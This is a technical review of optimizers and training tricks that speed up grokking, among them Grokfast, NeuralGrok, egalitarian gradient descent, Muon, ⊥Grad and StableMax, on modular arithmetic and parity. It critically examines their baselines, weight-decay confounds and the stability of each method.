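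Pagliardini, Ablin and Grangier (2024), in *The AdEMAMix Optimizer*, add a slow average of gradients only to the numerator of Adam's update, so the division doesn't cancel part of it. A constant gradient then produces steps 5 to 11 times as large at the settings they recommend. They note that Grokfast with Adam nests one average inside another, which reduces the influence of recent gradients. Their slow average spreads half of its weight over almost 7,000 steps, compared with about 34 for Grokfast's default, and they had to phase it in gradually to keep training from diverging. A language model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way on 101 billion tokens performed about as well as an AdamW model trained on 197 billion. This was ordinary language modelling, not a test of grokking, but it shows that old gradients can stay useful for thousands of steps.

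### Results on modular multiplication

The main experiment trained a two-layer transformer on multiplication modulo 97, with Adam and batches of 512. The baseline memorized the training data around step 400 and reached 95% test accuracy almost 40,000 steps later.

| Run | Weight decay | Grokking step | Speed-up over the baseline without decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 39,890 | 1 |
| Grokfast-MA from the start | 0 | 2,940 | 13.6 |
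| Grokfast-MA from step 500 | 0 | 1,920 | 20.8 |
| Slow part alone from step 500 | 0 | Did not converge | – |
| Grokfast-MA from the start | 0.01 | 790 | 50.5 |
| Grokfast-EMA from the start | 0.005 | 910 | 43.8 |

The window makes each step slower, so Grokfast-MA was only about 20 times faster than the baseline in wall-clock time. Grokfast-EMA kept almost all of its speed-up and was the fastest, taking 137 seconds compared with 5,984 for the baseline.

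Turning on the filter only after the network had memorized the training data saved another thousand steps. This fits the idea that the slow part of the gradient matters mainly for generalization.

The failure with the slow part alone is harder to reconcile with the idea that slow gradients drive generalization, because they should then be enough once the network has memorized. Lee and colleagues conclude that faster grokking needs both parts. Another possible explanation is that the gradients in a window of 100 are about 50 steps old on average, so the network corrects its mistakes too late. Similarly, when Pagliardini and colleagues increased AdamW's ordinary momentum, the optimizer responded less to recent gradients and the results got worse.

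Lee and colleagues also report that the network trained with Grokfast generalized at a point about 16 times closer to its starting weights than the baseline did, and they suggest that the filter guides training toward a nearer solution. But the Grokfast runs had weight decay and the baseline runs didn't, so decay may account for some of the difference. The reported numbers also can't be ordinary distances, because the reported direct distance from the starting weights to the generalizing weights is greater than the total distance by way of the memorizing weights. They would make sense as squared distances, in which case the true factor is about four.

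### Images, molecules and film reviews

Lee and colleagues also tested Grokfast-EMA on three tasks where earlier work had induced grokking with unusually large starting weights or very little data:

| Task | Network and data | Filter and weight decay | Baseline | With Grokfast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | Three-layer network, 1,000 images | $\alpha = 0.8$, $\lambda_g = 0.1$, decay 2 | 44,022 steps | 2,001 steps |
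| QM9, a property of molecules | Graph network, 100 molecules | $\alpha = 0.9$, $\lambda_g = 1$, decay 0.01 | Lowest validation loss 0.00659 | 0.00348 |
| IMDb, positive or negative film reviews | Two-layer recurrent network, 1,000 reviews | $\alpha = 0.98$, $\lambda_g = 2$, decay 10 | Best validation accuracy 84% | 90% |

The filter probably had little to do with the apparent 22-fold speed-up on MNIST. With $\lambda_g = 0.1$, it can amplify the gradient by at most 10%, while the weight decay of 2 is strong enough to halve the weights about every 350 steps at this learning rate. The starting weights were eight times larger than usual, and decay alone could undo that in about 1,000 steps. The paper doesn't state the baseline's weight decay, so the two effects can't be separated. The step counts are also puzzling, since they are given as steps to 95% validation accuracy but the reported final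 accuracies are 89.8% and 91.2%.

The reported gains on QM9 and IMDb are in the best result reached, not in speed. The IMDb run also used very strong weight decay.

### The baseline objection

The headline 50-fold speed-up compares a network that has both the filter and weight decay with one that has neither. *A Simple Method for Accelerating Grokking*, a 2026 LessWrong post, pointed this out after its baseline with weight decay grokked in about 2,000 steps. Compared with that baseline, Grokfast's 790 to 910 steps would be a speed-up of a little over two times. This is a rough estimate, because the 2,000 steps come from a different set-up from Lee and colleagues' code.

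A cleaner comparison comes from Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *NeuralGrok*. They gave every method a weight decay of 0.001 and used the settings that Lee and colleagues recommend for the rest of Grokfast. The table shows the first step at which each method reached 95% test accuracy, including their own method, NeuralGrok:

| Task | Standard training | Grokfast-MA | Grokfast-EMA | NeuralGrok |
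|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ mod 97 | 1,650 | 1,780 | 1,820 | 900 |
| $a-b$ mod 97 | 4,330 | 2,990 | 1,340 | 1,467 |
| $a\cdot b$ mod 97 | 1,280 | 1,150 | 1,400 | 918 |
| $a^2-b$ mod 97 | 4,820 | 3,830 | 2,730 | 1,845 |
| $ac+bd-e$ mod 7 | None within 1,000,000 | 8,853 | None within 1,000,000 | 1,896 |

On multiplication, the task behind the headline result, standard training with a little weight decay took 1,280 steps instead of 39,890. Grokfast-MA was 11% faster than that, and Grokfast-EMA was slower. Both versions were slower than standard training on addition, but Grokfast-EMA was over three times faster on subtraction. Of the three existing methods, only Grokfast-MA learned the hardest task.

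Lee and colleagues did not use a baseline with the same weight decay because, they report, a decay of 0.01 made training unstable without the filter. Zhou and colleagues found that standard training with this value failed to memorize at all. But these results only show that 0.01 is too high for an unfiltered network. A decay of 0.001 worked well.

Such small values probably matter because Lee and colleagues used Adam for this task. In AdamW, a decay of 0.01 would shrink the weights by less than 1% in 790 steps. PyTorch's version of Adam instead adds a multiple of each weight to its gradient, then rescales the sum. After memorization the training gradient is tiny, so even a weak decay term can dominate the sum and produce full-sized steps.

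This may also explain why stronger decay works with the filter. PyTorch adds the decay term after Grokfast has modified the gradient, so the filter amplifies only the training gradient. With $\lambda_g = 5$, the slow part of that gradient becomes six times larger relative to the decay. Relative to this part, a decay of 0.01 with the filter is about as strong as 0.0017 without it, close to the value that worked for Zhou and colleagues. A sweep of weight decay without the filter, including values around 0.002, would show how much of the gain remains.

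Grokfast-MA stayed stable, an advantage that the step counts don't show. After standard training first reached high test accuracy, its accuracy kept swinging between nearly 100% and less than 5%, and Grokfast-EMA was also unstable. Grokfast-MA would therefore probably compare better on the number of steps to sustained grokking.

Later tests of Grokfast have also been less favorable than the original. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) reports that a competing method sped up grokking more than Grokfast did. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026), adding Grokfast at $\lambda_g = 2$ to a loss that shapes the network's representations stalled the runs for all ten seeds.

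### Learning the transformation with NeuralGrok

Grokfast applies a fixed rule to the gradient. Zhou and colleagues instead train a second, small neural network, which they call the neural amplifier, to find a transformation that improves generalization. They first split the training set 49 to 1. The larger part trains the main network, and the smaller part, about 94 examples on the tasks modulo 97, serves as a check on whether the main network is learning something general. Training then works as follows:

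1. Compute the main network's gradient $g$ on a batch from the larger part.
2. Pass each entry of $g$ through the amplifier to get a score, and turn the scores into positive weights $p$ that sum to one.
3. Multiply each gradient entry by its weight, rescale the whole gradient to a fixed length $c$, and give it to the optimizer:

$$g' = c\,\frac{p\odot g}{\lVert p\odot g\rVert}$$

4. Every four steps, copy the main network and take a trial step with a transformed gradient. Measure the copy's loss on the smaller part of the data, and adjust the amplifier to reduce that loss.

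This is a two-level optimization, since the amplifier learns from how its output affects another network's learning. On the hardest task, Zhou and colleagues updated the amplifier at every step.

NeuralGrok doesn't necessarily amplify the slow part of the gradient. In the published code, the amplifier's only input is the current value of one gradient entry at a time. Without values from earlier steps, it can learn to weight entries by their size but not by how steady they have been. All the weights in $p$ are positive, so it can't reverse the sign of an entry.

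With $c = 1$, NeuralGrok was 1.4 to 3 times faster than standard training on the four simpler tasks, and on the hardest task it was 4.7 times faster than Grokfast-MA. These figures count only the main network's training steps. Each update of the amplifier also requires a trial step and another gradient computation, so the saving in time must be smaller.

Part of the benefit comes from the rescaling in step 3. Zhou and colleagues tried standard training with the gradient rescaled to length 1 and no amplifier. The network learned the hardest task, which it had failed to learn within a million steps without rescaling. Rescaling also removed most of the instability on addition. It worked for lengths of 0.5, 1 and 2, with 0.5 the fastest, but training collapsed at 0.01. If weight decay enters through the gradient here as well, rescaling may help by keeping the training gradient from becoming too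 small relative to the decay term.

Rescaling is much simpler than training an amplifier, so it is worth trying first. For difficult arithmetic tasks, Zhou and colleagues recommend combining it with a small weight decay. NeuralGrok was less sensitive to the choice of length and reached perfect test accuracy on addition after about 1,300 steps for any $c$ from 0.2 to 1.

A trained amplifier is also of little use on other tasks. When Zhou and colleagues transferred amplifiers to subtraction, a clear gap between memorization and generalization remained, even if the amplifier had been trained on the closely related task of addition. NeuralGrok would therefore need a new amplifier for each task.

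### Adding weight decay only after memorization

The LessWrong post proposes a simpler method called delayed compression. Once the network reaches 99% training accuracy, the method adds a penalty to the loss equal to 0.01 times the squared Frobenius norm of the weight matrices (the sum of their squared entries). The gradient of this penalty with respect to each weight is 0.02 times that weight, so with Adam the method is almost the same as switching on a weight decay of 0.02 after memorization.

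The author compared it with Grokfast-EMA in Lee and colleagues' own code, with a limit of 2,000 steps and after searching for good settings for both methods. The repository, published by vuciv as *Delayed Compression*, gives these numbers of steps to 95% test accuracy:

| Operation modulo 97 | Grokfast-EMA | Delayed compression |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1,300 | 720 |
| Subtraction | 1,190 | 1,040 |
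| Multiplication | 710 | 710 |
| Division | Not reached | 980 |

The author claims in the post's summary that grokking takes about half as many steps as with Grokfast, but this is close to true only for addition. Grokfast might have succeeded on division with a longer training limit. The author says results were similar across several seeds but doesn't report the spread.

The larger problem is that networks trained with delayed compression lost accuracy after they had generalized. The author attributes this to continued pressure from the penalty and suggests reducing it over time. Until someone tests that, the method is mainly useful for reaching high accuracy once and saving the network at that point. The comparison also lacks a run with ordinary weight decay from the start, so it doesn't show whether the delay itself helps.

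### Critically damped momentum

*Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization* (Muscarnera, Ruhrberg Estévez et al., 2026) introduces GROKtimizer, an optimizer that also leaves weight decay off until the network has memorized the training data. It then switches to momentum, with a strength chosen to shrink the weights as fast as possible.

The theory assumes that after memorization there are many flat directions, in which the weights can move without changing the training loss. As in ridge regression, only weight decay acts there, at the usual rate of $\eta\lambda$ per step under plain gradient descent. Momentum adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous movement:

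$$w_{k+1} = w_k + \beta\,(w_k - w_{k-1}) - \eta\lambda\,w_k$$

To see how fast the weight shrinks, we can look for solutions of the form $w_k = r^k$. Substituting this gives

$$r^2 - (1+\beta-\eta\lambda)\,r + \beta = 0$$

The best choice of $\beta$ makes the two solutions of this equation equal. That happens at

$$\beta = \left(1-\sqrt{\eta\lambda}\right)^2 \approx 1 - 2\sqrt{\eta\lambda}, \qquad\text{where } r = 1-\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$$

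Muscarnera and colleagues use the approximate formula. Physicists call this situation critical damping. A mass on a spring swings back and forth if there is too little friction and returns slowly if there is too much, and critical damping is the boundary between the two. Here, too much momentum makes the network's weights overshoot zero, and too little makes them approach it slowly.

The time needed is now proportional to $1/\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$ instead of $1/(\eta\lambda)$, so the advantage of momentum grows as weight decay gets weaker. With $\eta\lambda = 0.0001$, plain gradient descent takes about 6,900 steps to halve a weight in a flat direction, while critically damped momentum ($\beta = 0.98$) takes about 170, starting from rest.

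The other directions, in which the loss is curved, limit the learning rate. If $\lambda_{\max}$ is the greatest curvature of the loss, the largest stable learning rate is approximately $4/\lambda_{\max}$. One can tune the learning rate in the second phase or estimate $\lambda_{\max}$ before that phase begins. Muscarnera and colleagues needed 10 to 20 iterations to estimate it.

They tested the method on addition modulo 31, with a network of three hidden layers, half the table for training and a weight decay of 0.00001. After 10,000 epochs, the mean test accuracies over ten seeds were:

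| Optimizer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| GROKtimizer | 95.1% |
| Adam | 70.1% |
| SGD | 1.8% |
| AdamW | 0.0% |

The second phase added almost no running time. A higher learning rate alone doesn't explain the result, because Adam became unstable when given the same increased rate after memorization.

The comparison with AdamW is unfair, though, because AdamW had practically no weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.00001, decay alone would take about 69 million steps to halve the weights. The same value could have a much larger effect in Adam if the decay went through the gradient. AdamW settings that work for modular addition elsewhere use a weight decay of about 1, which is 100,000 times larger. Muscarnera and colleagues also report accuracy after a fixed amount of training rather than the grokking step, so a speed-up can't be calculated, and they don't include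 Grokfast in the comparison.

GROKtimizer also did well outside arithmetic when there was very little data. On a leukemia dataset with many more gene measurements than patients, a linear classifier trained with GROKtimizer reached 80% test accuracy, compared with 57% with Adam. In language models with 14 and 38 million parameters, the second phase lowered the validation loss only slightly. Adam could reach a smaller weight norm in these models and still have a higher validation loss, so shrinking the weights faster may be of limited use for them.

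## Optimizers that change the direction of each update

The methods in this section change the direction in which a whole weight matrix, or the whole network, moves, whereas Grokfast and NeuralGrok rescale the individual entries of a gradient. Egalitarian gradient descent and Muon make a matrix move equally fast along all the directions in its gradient. ⊥Grad removes the direction that only makes the network's outputs larger. All three can cut the number of steps to generalization, but part of the gain disappears when the baseline has a better learning rate or when the network also has to keep its accuracy.

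### A problem with one slow direction

Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2026), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, explain the delay with a linear classifier that has two inputs. The sign of the first feature, $x_1$, is the correct label. The second feature, $x_2$, is irrelevant and has a small variance $\varepsilon$. The training points lie well away from the boundary $x_1 = 0$, so they are easy to separate. The test points lie close to that boundary. At every test point, $x_2$ has the opposite sign to $x_1$, and $|x_2| \ge |x_1|/q$ for some constant $q$.

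With squared error and many training examples, the gradient for the two weights is

$$g_1 = m\,(w_1 - w_1^*) \qquad\qquad g_2 = \varepsilon\,w_2$$

where $w_1^*$ is the best value of the first weight and $m$ is the mean square of $x_1$ in the training data, which is greater than 1. The best value of the second weight is zero. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the two errors by constant factors, so after $k$ steps

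$$w_1^{(k)} - w_1^* = (1-\eta m)^k\,\bigl(w_1^{(0)} - w_1^*\bigr) \qquad\qquad w_2^{(k)} = (1-\eta\varepsilon)^k\,w_2^{(0)}$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the first error shrinks by more than 10% per step and the second by only 0.1%. The model soon classifies the training points correctly, because $x_2$ is small compared with $x_1$ there. It gets a test point wrong whenever $w_2|x_2| > w_1|x_1|$, and this holds for every test point as long as $w_2 > q\,w_1$. If $w_2$ starts above that level, test accuracy stays at zero for about

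$$k^* \approx \frac{1}{\eta\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{w_2^{(0)}}{q\,w_1^*}$$

steps. Here $1/(\eta\varepsilon)$ is 1,000, so a slow weight that starts at ten times the threshold takes about 2,300 steps to reach it. If it starts below the threshold, there is no long plateau. The formula resembles the weight-decay clock, with $\varepsilon$ in place of $\lambda$: the data themselves push the superfluous weight toward zero, but very weakly.

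The example relies on test points that are harder than the training points. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob also analyse a version in which the training and test points come from the same distribution, and find a plateau in test accuracy of the same order. But a model with only two weights and plenty of data has nearly the same accuracy on both sets, so its training accuracy would have the same plateau, which is slow learning rather than grokking.

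The remedy in this example is to multiply the gradient by the inverse of the input covariance, which divides $g_1$ by $m$ and $g_2$ by $\varepsilon$. Each step then multiplies both errors by $1-\eta$, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. Reducing the slow error a hundredfold takes 44 steps instead of about 4,600.

### Egalitarian gradient descent

For a neural network, Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob apply a similar correction to each layer's gradient matrix $G$. The singular value decomposition $G = USV^\top$ splits the matrix into pairs of directions, held in the columns of $U$ and $V$, and the diagonal matrix $S$ holds the strength of the gradient along each pair. Egalitarian gradient descent (EGD) keeps the directions and sets every nonzero strength to one:

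$$\tilde G = (GG^\top)^{-1/2}\,G = US^{-1}U^\top\,USV^\top = UV^\top$$

Suppose that a layer with two inputs and two outputs has to move by one unit in each of two entries, and that the second input has variance $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The gradient is then

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad UV^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, plain gradient descent initially moves the second entry by 0.001 per step, then slows down. EGD moves both entries by 0.1 per step and arrives after ten steps, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$.

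The proof for the two-feature classifier covers a related method that uses the inverse covariance, not EGD itself. The classifier has a single row of weights, so $UV^\top$ is just the gradient divided by its length, which leaves the slow direction as slow relative to the other as before. The evidence for EGD in networks therefore comes from experiments.

Orthogonalized updates also stay the same size however small the gradient becomes, as long as the number of directions in $UV^\top$ doesn't change, so the weights keep moving after the training loss has flattened. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, used such updates to train networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31. Between steps 4,500 and 12,000, the training loss varied by less than 8% in each of 20 runs and training accuracy stayed perfect, while test accuracy rose from zero to above 90%.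 They studied how features change and did not measure a speed-up.

A fixed step length prevents the weights from settling. In the small example above, an entry that is 0.03 away from its target would overshoot it by 0.07. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob switch EGD off once accuracy on a validation set passes a chosen threshold, and continue with ordinary gradients. They do this to save computation, but it should also help the network keep its solution. The rule requires held-out examples, which are harder to spare when the training set is small.

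### Results on arithmetic and parity

The main experiments with EGD use a ReLU network with one hidden layer and apply EGD only to that layer. The tasks include modular arithmetic and sparse parity. In sparse parity, the input is a string of $n$ bits, and the label depends on whether the number of 1s among $k$ secretly chosen bits is odd or even. The table gives the number of epochs to 95% test accuracy, with the time in seconds in brackets.

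| Task | Plain SGD | EGD, exact decomposition | EGD, approximate decomposition | Column normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition mod 79 | 10,099 (133) | 222 (12.5) | 224 (11.1) | 863 (15.4) |
| Addition mod 97 | 5,392 (157) | 116 (10.9) | 139 (11.5) | 328 (10.3) |
| Addition mod 127 | 3,293 (124) | 62 (11.4) | 76 (10.1) | 133 (5.9) |
| Parity, $n=400$, $k=2$ | 7,873 (409) | 109 (28.3) | 42 (9.1) | 520 (40.4) |
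| Parity, $n=100$, $k=3$ | 1,784 (89) | 115 (36.3) | 76 (13.5) | 120 (8.8) |
| Parity, $n=50$, $k=4$ | 5,273 (253) | 254 (50.5) | 176 (27.6) | Not reached |

Exact EGD was 45 to 53 times faster than plain SGD on addition and 15 to 72 times faster on parity, measured in epochs. Results on multiplication were almost the same as on addition. The speed-up falls to between 2.5 and 14.5 times when measured in running time, because decomposing the gradient at every step takes time. On addition modulo 97, the decomposition raised the time per epoch from 29 to 94 milliseconds.

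The approximate version uses a randomized decomposition to find the strongest directions of the gradient, up to a chosen number called the rank, and EGD discards the rest. On addition, a rank of 128 kept most of the benefit, but a rank of 64 roughly doubled the number of epochs. On every parity task, the best rank beat the exact method. The parity result is hard to reconcile with the explanation in terms of slow directions, because a low rank discards exactly the weakest ones. On parity, at least, many of these may contain mostly noise.

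The rank is also an extra setting to tune. The table shows the best rank for each parity task, and other choices did much worse. With $k=2$, a rank of 10 took 2,586 epochs, and with $k=4$, a rank of 40 never reached 95%, although 10, 20 and 30 all did. Column normalization is a substitute that takes less computation and divides each column of the gradient by its length. It was often the fastest in seconds but failed on the hardest parity task.

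Weight decay can't account for the speed-up. On addition modulo 97, exact EGD needed fewer than 1,200 updates to grok, and at the settings used, decay alone would shrink the weights by only about 8% over that many updates.

Longer steps may account for much of EGD's speedup. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob list one learning rate per task, 0.7 for modular arithmetic. In their plots for addition modulo 97, the singular values of the hidden layer's gradient appear to be at most about 0.01. EGD sets them all to one, so at the same learning rate it moves the weights at least a hundred times faster in every direction. The paper's plots of the weights also show very large first steps with EGD. A fair control would rescale the plain gradient to the same total length without equalizing its directions. This control could do well, since rescaling alone helped standard training in the NeuralGrok experiments.

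On a two-layer transformer trained with Adam on multiplication modulo 97, exact EGD reached 95% after 1,170 steps but was extremely unstable. The rank-36 approximation was stable and took 980 steps, compared with 910 for Grokfast and 55,780 for plain Adam. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob took the settings from the Grokfast paper, where the baseline had no weight decay. In the NeuralGrok comparison, standard training with a little weight decay needed 1,280 steps, so the gain over a tuned baseline is probably modest.

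### Muon

Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues released in 2024, performs almost the same operation on a running average of past gradients. For each weight matrix $W$ it computes

$$B_t = \mu B_{t-1} + G_t \qquad O_t \approx UV^\top \text{ of } B_t \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\gamma\,O_t$$

where $\mu$ sets how long past gradients count. The factor $\gamma = \sqrt{\max(1,\,n_\text{out}/n_\text{in})}$ gives larger steps to matrices with more outputs than inputs. Embeddings, output weights and biases usually stay with AdamW.

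Muon avoids the expensive decomposition by using the Newton–Schulz iteration. It first divides $B_t$ by its Frobenius norm, so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then repeats

$$X \leftarrow aX + b\,(XX^\top)X + c\,(XX^\top)^2X$$

This keeps the directions unchanged and maps each singular value $s$ to $as + bs^3 + cs^5$. The usual coefficients, $a = 3.4445$, $b = -4.775$ and $c = 2.0315$, push the values toward 1. A single iteration still leaves weak directions much weaker than strong ones, since a singular value of 0.8 becomes 0.98 but a value of 0.01 becomes only 0.034. After five iterations, the default, the value that started at 0.01 has risen to 0.70.

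In *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking*, Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold (2025) compared Muon with AdamW on modular arithmetic, greatest common divisors and the parity of ten-bit numbers. They combined each optimizer with three ways of turning outputs into probabilities and repeated the runs with several seeds. Muon reached 95% validation accuracy after 102.89 epochs on average and AdamW after 153.09, so Muon was about 1.5 times as fast.

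These averages combine all tasks, so it is unclear which tasks Muon helped most. Muon and AdamW had equivalent weight decay, but the comparison doesn't include a search over AdamW's learning rate. Addition and division also used 80% of the table for training, which usually leaves little delay in generalization to remove.

### Which part of Muon gives the gain

Tveit and colleagues credited both the orthogonalization and the scaling of the updates. Wang tested the two separately on addition modulo 97, with a one-layer transformer, 40% of the table and a learning rate of 0.001. These are averages over five seeds:

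| Update to the weight matrices | First step at 95% |
|---|---|
| Orthogonalized and scaled (Muon) | 1,856 |
| Orthogonalized only | 1,744 |
| Scaled only | 3,088 |
| AdamW | 2,372 |

Orthogonalization alone did as well as full Muon, while scaling alone did no better than AdamW and its results varied widely between seeds. Scaling even seemed to do harm on subtraction, where full Muon took 8,925 steps and failed on one seed in five, compared with 6,230 steps for Muon without scaling and 5,850 for AdamW. Wang concludes that scaling can be dropped without hurting performance.

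The scaled-only variant is a weak control for the same reason that plain SGD is a weak control for EGD. Without orthogonalization, each update shrinks with the gradient, which becomes tiny after memorization. The comparison with AdamW is more informative because AdamW also takes sizeable steps when gradients are small. For a 128 × 128 matrix, an AdamW step can be up to $128\eta$ long, while an orthogonalized step is about $11\eta$ long. Muon reached 95% sooner without a longer maximum step, which suggests that the direction of its updates matters.

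Wang also found that the two optimizers reach different solutions. When the networks generalized, the largest singular value was 5.5 with Muon and 15.9 with AdamW. AdamW's embeddings concentrated on a few Fourier frequencies, as in the solution that Nanda and colleagues described, whereas Muon's had a nearly even spectrum. To check that Muon hadn't left the random starting embeddings in place, Wang measured how far they had moved. The distance was about 0.99 times their initial length with either optimizer. But weight decay would produce nearly the same distance by shrinking the embeddings almost to zero, so the check doesn't show that Muon learned a different code in them.

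### Speed against stability

Since orthogonalization gives the gain, more of it might be expected to help further. Wang found the opposite for the first crossing of 95%. A variant with one Newton–Schulz iteration and no scaling crossed earliest, but on six of eight seeds its accuracy later collapsed, to as low as 23–38%. The sustained grokking step gives a different ranking:

| Optimizer (8 seeds) | First step at 95% | Rank | Sustained grokking step | Rank |
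|---|---|---|---|---|
| One iteration, no scaling | 1,395 | 1 | 3,800 | 3 |
| Five iterations, no scaling | 1,630 | 2 | 1,630 | 1 |
| Muon (five iterations, scaling) | 1,750 | 3 | 1,750 | 2 |
| AdamW | 2,388 | 4 | 4,932 | 4 |

The single iteration takes 20% fewer steps than Muon by the first measure, but more than twice as long by the second. Someone who stops training and saves the network at the first crossing can use the single iteration, which also needs somewhat less computation per step. Anyone who has to continue training would do better with five iterations.

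Wang suggests that incomplete orthogonalization, together with weight decay, lets the network drift away from the solution. This is a guess, but larger steps did make the problem worse, as they should if it is right. The next table comes from a separate sweep with four seeds per setting. Each cell gives the first step at 95%, then the sustained grokking step.

| Optimizer | Learning rate 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
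|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 6,750 / 7,633 (first crossing on 3 of 4 seeds) | 2,381 / 6,044 | 838 / 7,769 |
| Muon | 5,481 / 5,481 | 1,856 / 4,744 | 881 / 6,631 |
| Five iterations, no scaling | 5,925 / 5,925 | 1,738 / 4,550 | 731 / 7,019 |
| One iteration, no scaling | 4,875 / 4,875 | 1,512 / 5,438 | 662 / 7,600 |

One iteration is the fastest setting at the lowest learning rate, and it is perfectly stable there. At the highest learning rate, every optimizer crosses the threshold early but then takes thousands of steps to stabilize.

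The sweep also weakens the evidence that Muon saves steps. With the best learning rate for each optimizer, AdamW first crosses 95% at step 838 and Muon at step 881, so Muon is slightly slower than the tuned baseline. Muon's best sustained step is still earlier, at 4,744 compared with 6,044 for AdamW, a speed-up of about 1.3.

At a learning rate of 0.001, Muon looks perfectly stable in the first table, with a sustained step of 1,750, but its sustained step in the sweep is 4,744. This is most likely because the sweep ran for longer. Sustained steps in the sweep reach 7,769, whereas the earlier values are all below 5,000, and a collapse at step 6,000 would go unseen in a run that stops at step 5,000. The sustained grokking step is therefore comparable only between runs of equal length and is best reported with that length.

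*Second-Order Muon Done Right* contains an even sharper reversal. It introduces Go-Muon, which rescales the averaged gradient before and after orthogonalization, using statistics of each layer's inputs and of the gradients at its outputs. On addition modulo 107, Go-Muon first reached 99% accuracy at step 220 and Muon at step 4,520, an apparent 20-fold speed-up. But Go-Muon's accuracy later fell below 99% and didn't return for good until step 4,480, only 40 steps before Muon first reached 99%.

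On addition modulo 103, the step counts were 290 and 2,320. Each comparison used a single seed, and the same runs were used to choose the learning rates. Muon's selected rate of 0.16 was the lowest tried for it, whereas the search also tried 0.08 for Go-Muon. A lower rate might have made the Muon baseline faster.

### When the gradient mostly scales up the outputs

Making an update equally large in every direction doesn't help if some directions are useless. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that one useless direction dominates the gradient after memorization, because moving along it lowers the loss by making the model more confident without changing its predictions.

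A classifier outputs one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_k$ into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class $y$:

$$L = -\ln\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}} = \ln\left(1+e^{-m}\right) \qquad\text{with}\qquad m = z_y - \ln\sum_{j\neq y}e^{z_j}$$

The margin $m$ is how far the correct logit exceeds the others. Once the network classifies an example correctly, doubling all the logits lowers the loss without changing the prediction. Prieto and colleagues call this *naïve loss minimization*.

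In a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no bias terms, multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the logits by $c^L$, so gradient descent can lower the loss just by moving the weights further in the direction they already point. Prieto and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 between this direction and the updates in their networks' output layers (1 would mean perfect alignment).

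The logits eventually grow so large that rounding changes the computed loss. Standard 32-bit numbers have about seven significant digits, so adding a number much smaller than $10^{-7}$ to 1 gives exactly 1. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) puts the threshold at a margin of about 16.6. In arithmetic modulo 97, for example, a network passes it when the correct logit is 22 above each of the 96 others, since $22 - \ln 96 \approx 17.4$. Beyond the threshold, the computed loss and the gradient for the correct class are both zero. Prieto and colleagues call this *softmax collapse*.

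They tested whether collapse prevents grokking by training networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. With enough training data, test accuracy began to rise, then stopped when collapse set in. Computing the softmax with 64-bit numbers delayed collapse and let test accuracy rise further. With only 40% of the addition table as training data, collapse came before test accuracy improved. In a more direct test, they took a network that was generalizing and set the gradient for the correct class to zero from epoch 6,000 onward. Generalization stopped in much the same way.

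These results offer another explanation of why weight decay helps: it pulls the weights back along the direction in which naïve loss minimization pushes them. They also help explain why some networks grok without weight decay. With more training data, memorizing takes longer and collapse comes later, so the network may generalize first.

### Removing the scaling direction

⊥Grad, pronounced "ortho-grad", removes the part of the gradient that points along the current weights:

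$$\nabla_\perp L(\theta) = \nabla L(\theta) - \frac{\theta^\top\nabla L(\theta)}{\theta^\top\theta}\,\theta \qquad\qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\perp L(\theta_t)$$

For example, suppose the weights are $(3, 4)$ and the gradient is $(-4, -2)$. Plain gradient descent would move the weights in the direction $(4, 2)$, which makes the weight vector longer. The product $\theta^\top\nabla L$ is $-20$ and $\theta^\top\theta$ is $25$, so ⊥Grad adds $0.8 \times (3, 4)$ to the gradient and gets $(-1.6, 1.2)$. The weights now move in the direction $(1.6, -1.2)$, at a right angle to $(3, 4)$. A small step in this direction still lowers the loss, unless the projected gradient is zero.

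The projection can also come before other optimizers. AdamW would then divide each entry by its own running average, so the final update would be only roughly perpendicular to the weights.

A transformer trained on subtraction modulo 113 with SGD and ⊥Grad, but no weight decay, reached perfect test accuracy within 400 steps. Its training and test accuracy rose together, without the delay seen in grokking. The same optimizers made no progress on the test set without ⊥Grad's projection or weight decay.

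Prieto and colleagues also compared ⊥Grad with AdamW at a tuned weight decay, a kind of baseline that Grokfast's original experiments lacked. On addition modulo 113, raising AdamW's weight decay shortened the delay before generalization, but at a value of 8 the network no longer generalized fully. ⊥Grad without weight decay generalized sooner than the best of these AdamW runs. This is stronger evidence than a comparison with an untuned baseline, though they did not tune the learning rate.

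### StableMax and an exact correction

StableMax leaves the gradient direction alone and changes the loss so that rounding errors don't arise. It replaces the exponential in softmax by a function $s$ that grows much more slowly:

$$\text{StableMax}(z_i) = \frac{s(z_i)}{\sum_j s(z_j)} \qquad\qquad s(x) = \begin{cases} x+1 & \text{if } x\ge 0 \\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{1-x} & \text{if } x<0\end{cases}$$

If the correct logit is 20 and the 96 others are 0, softmax gives the correct class a probability of 0.9999998. StableMax gives it $21/(21+96)$, or about 0.18, so the gradient is still large.

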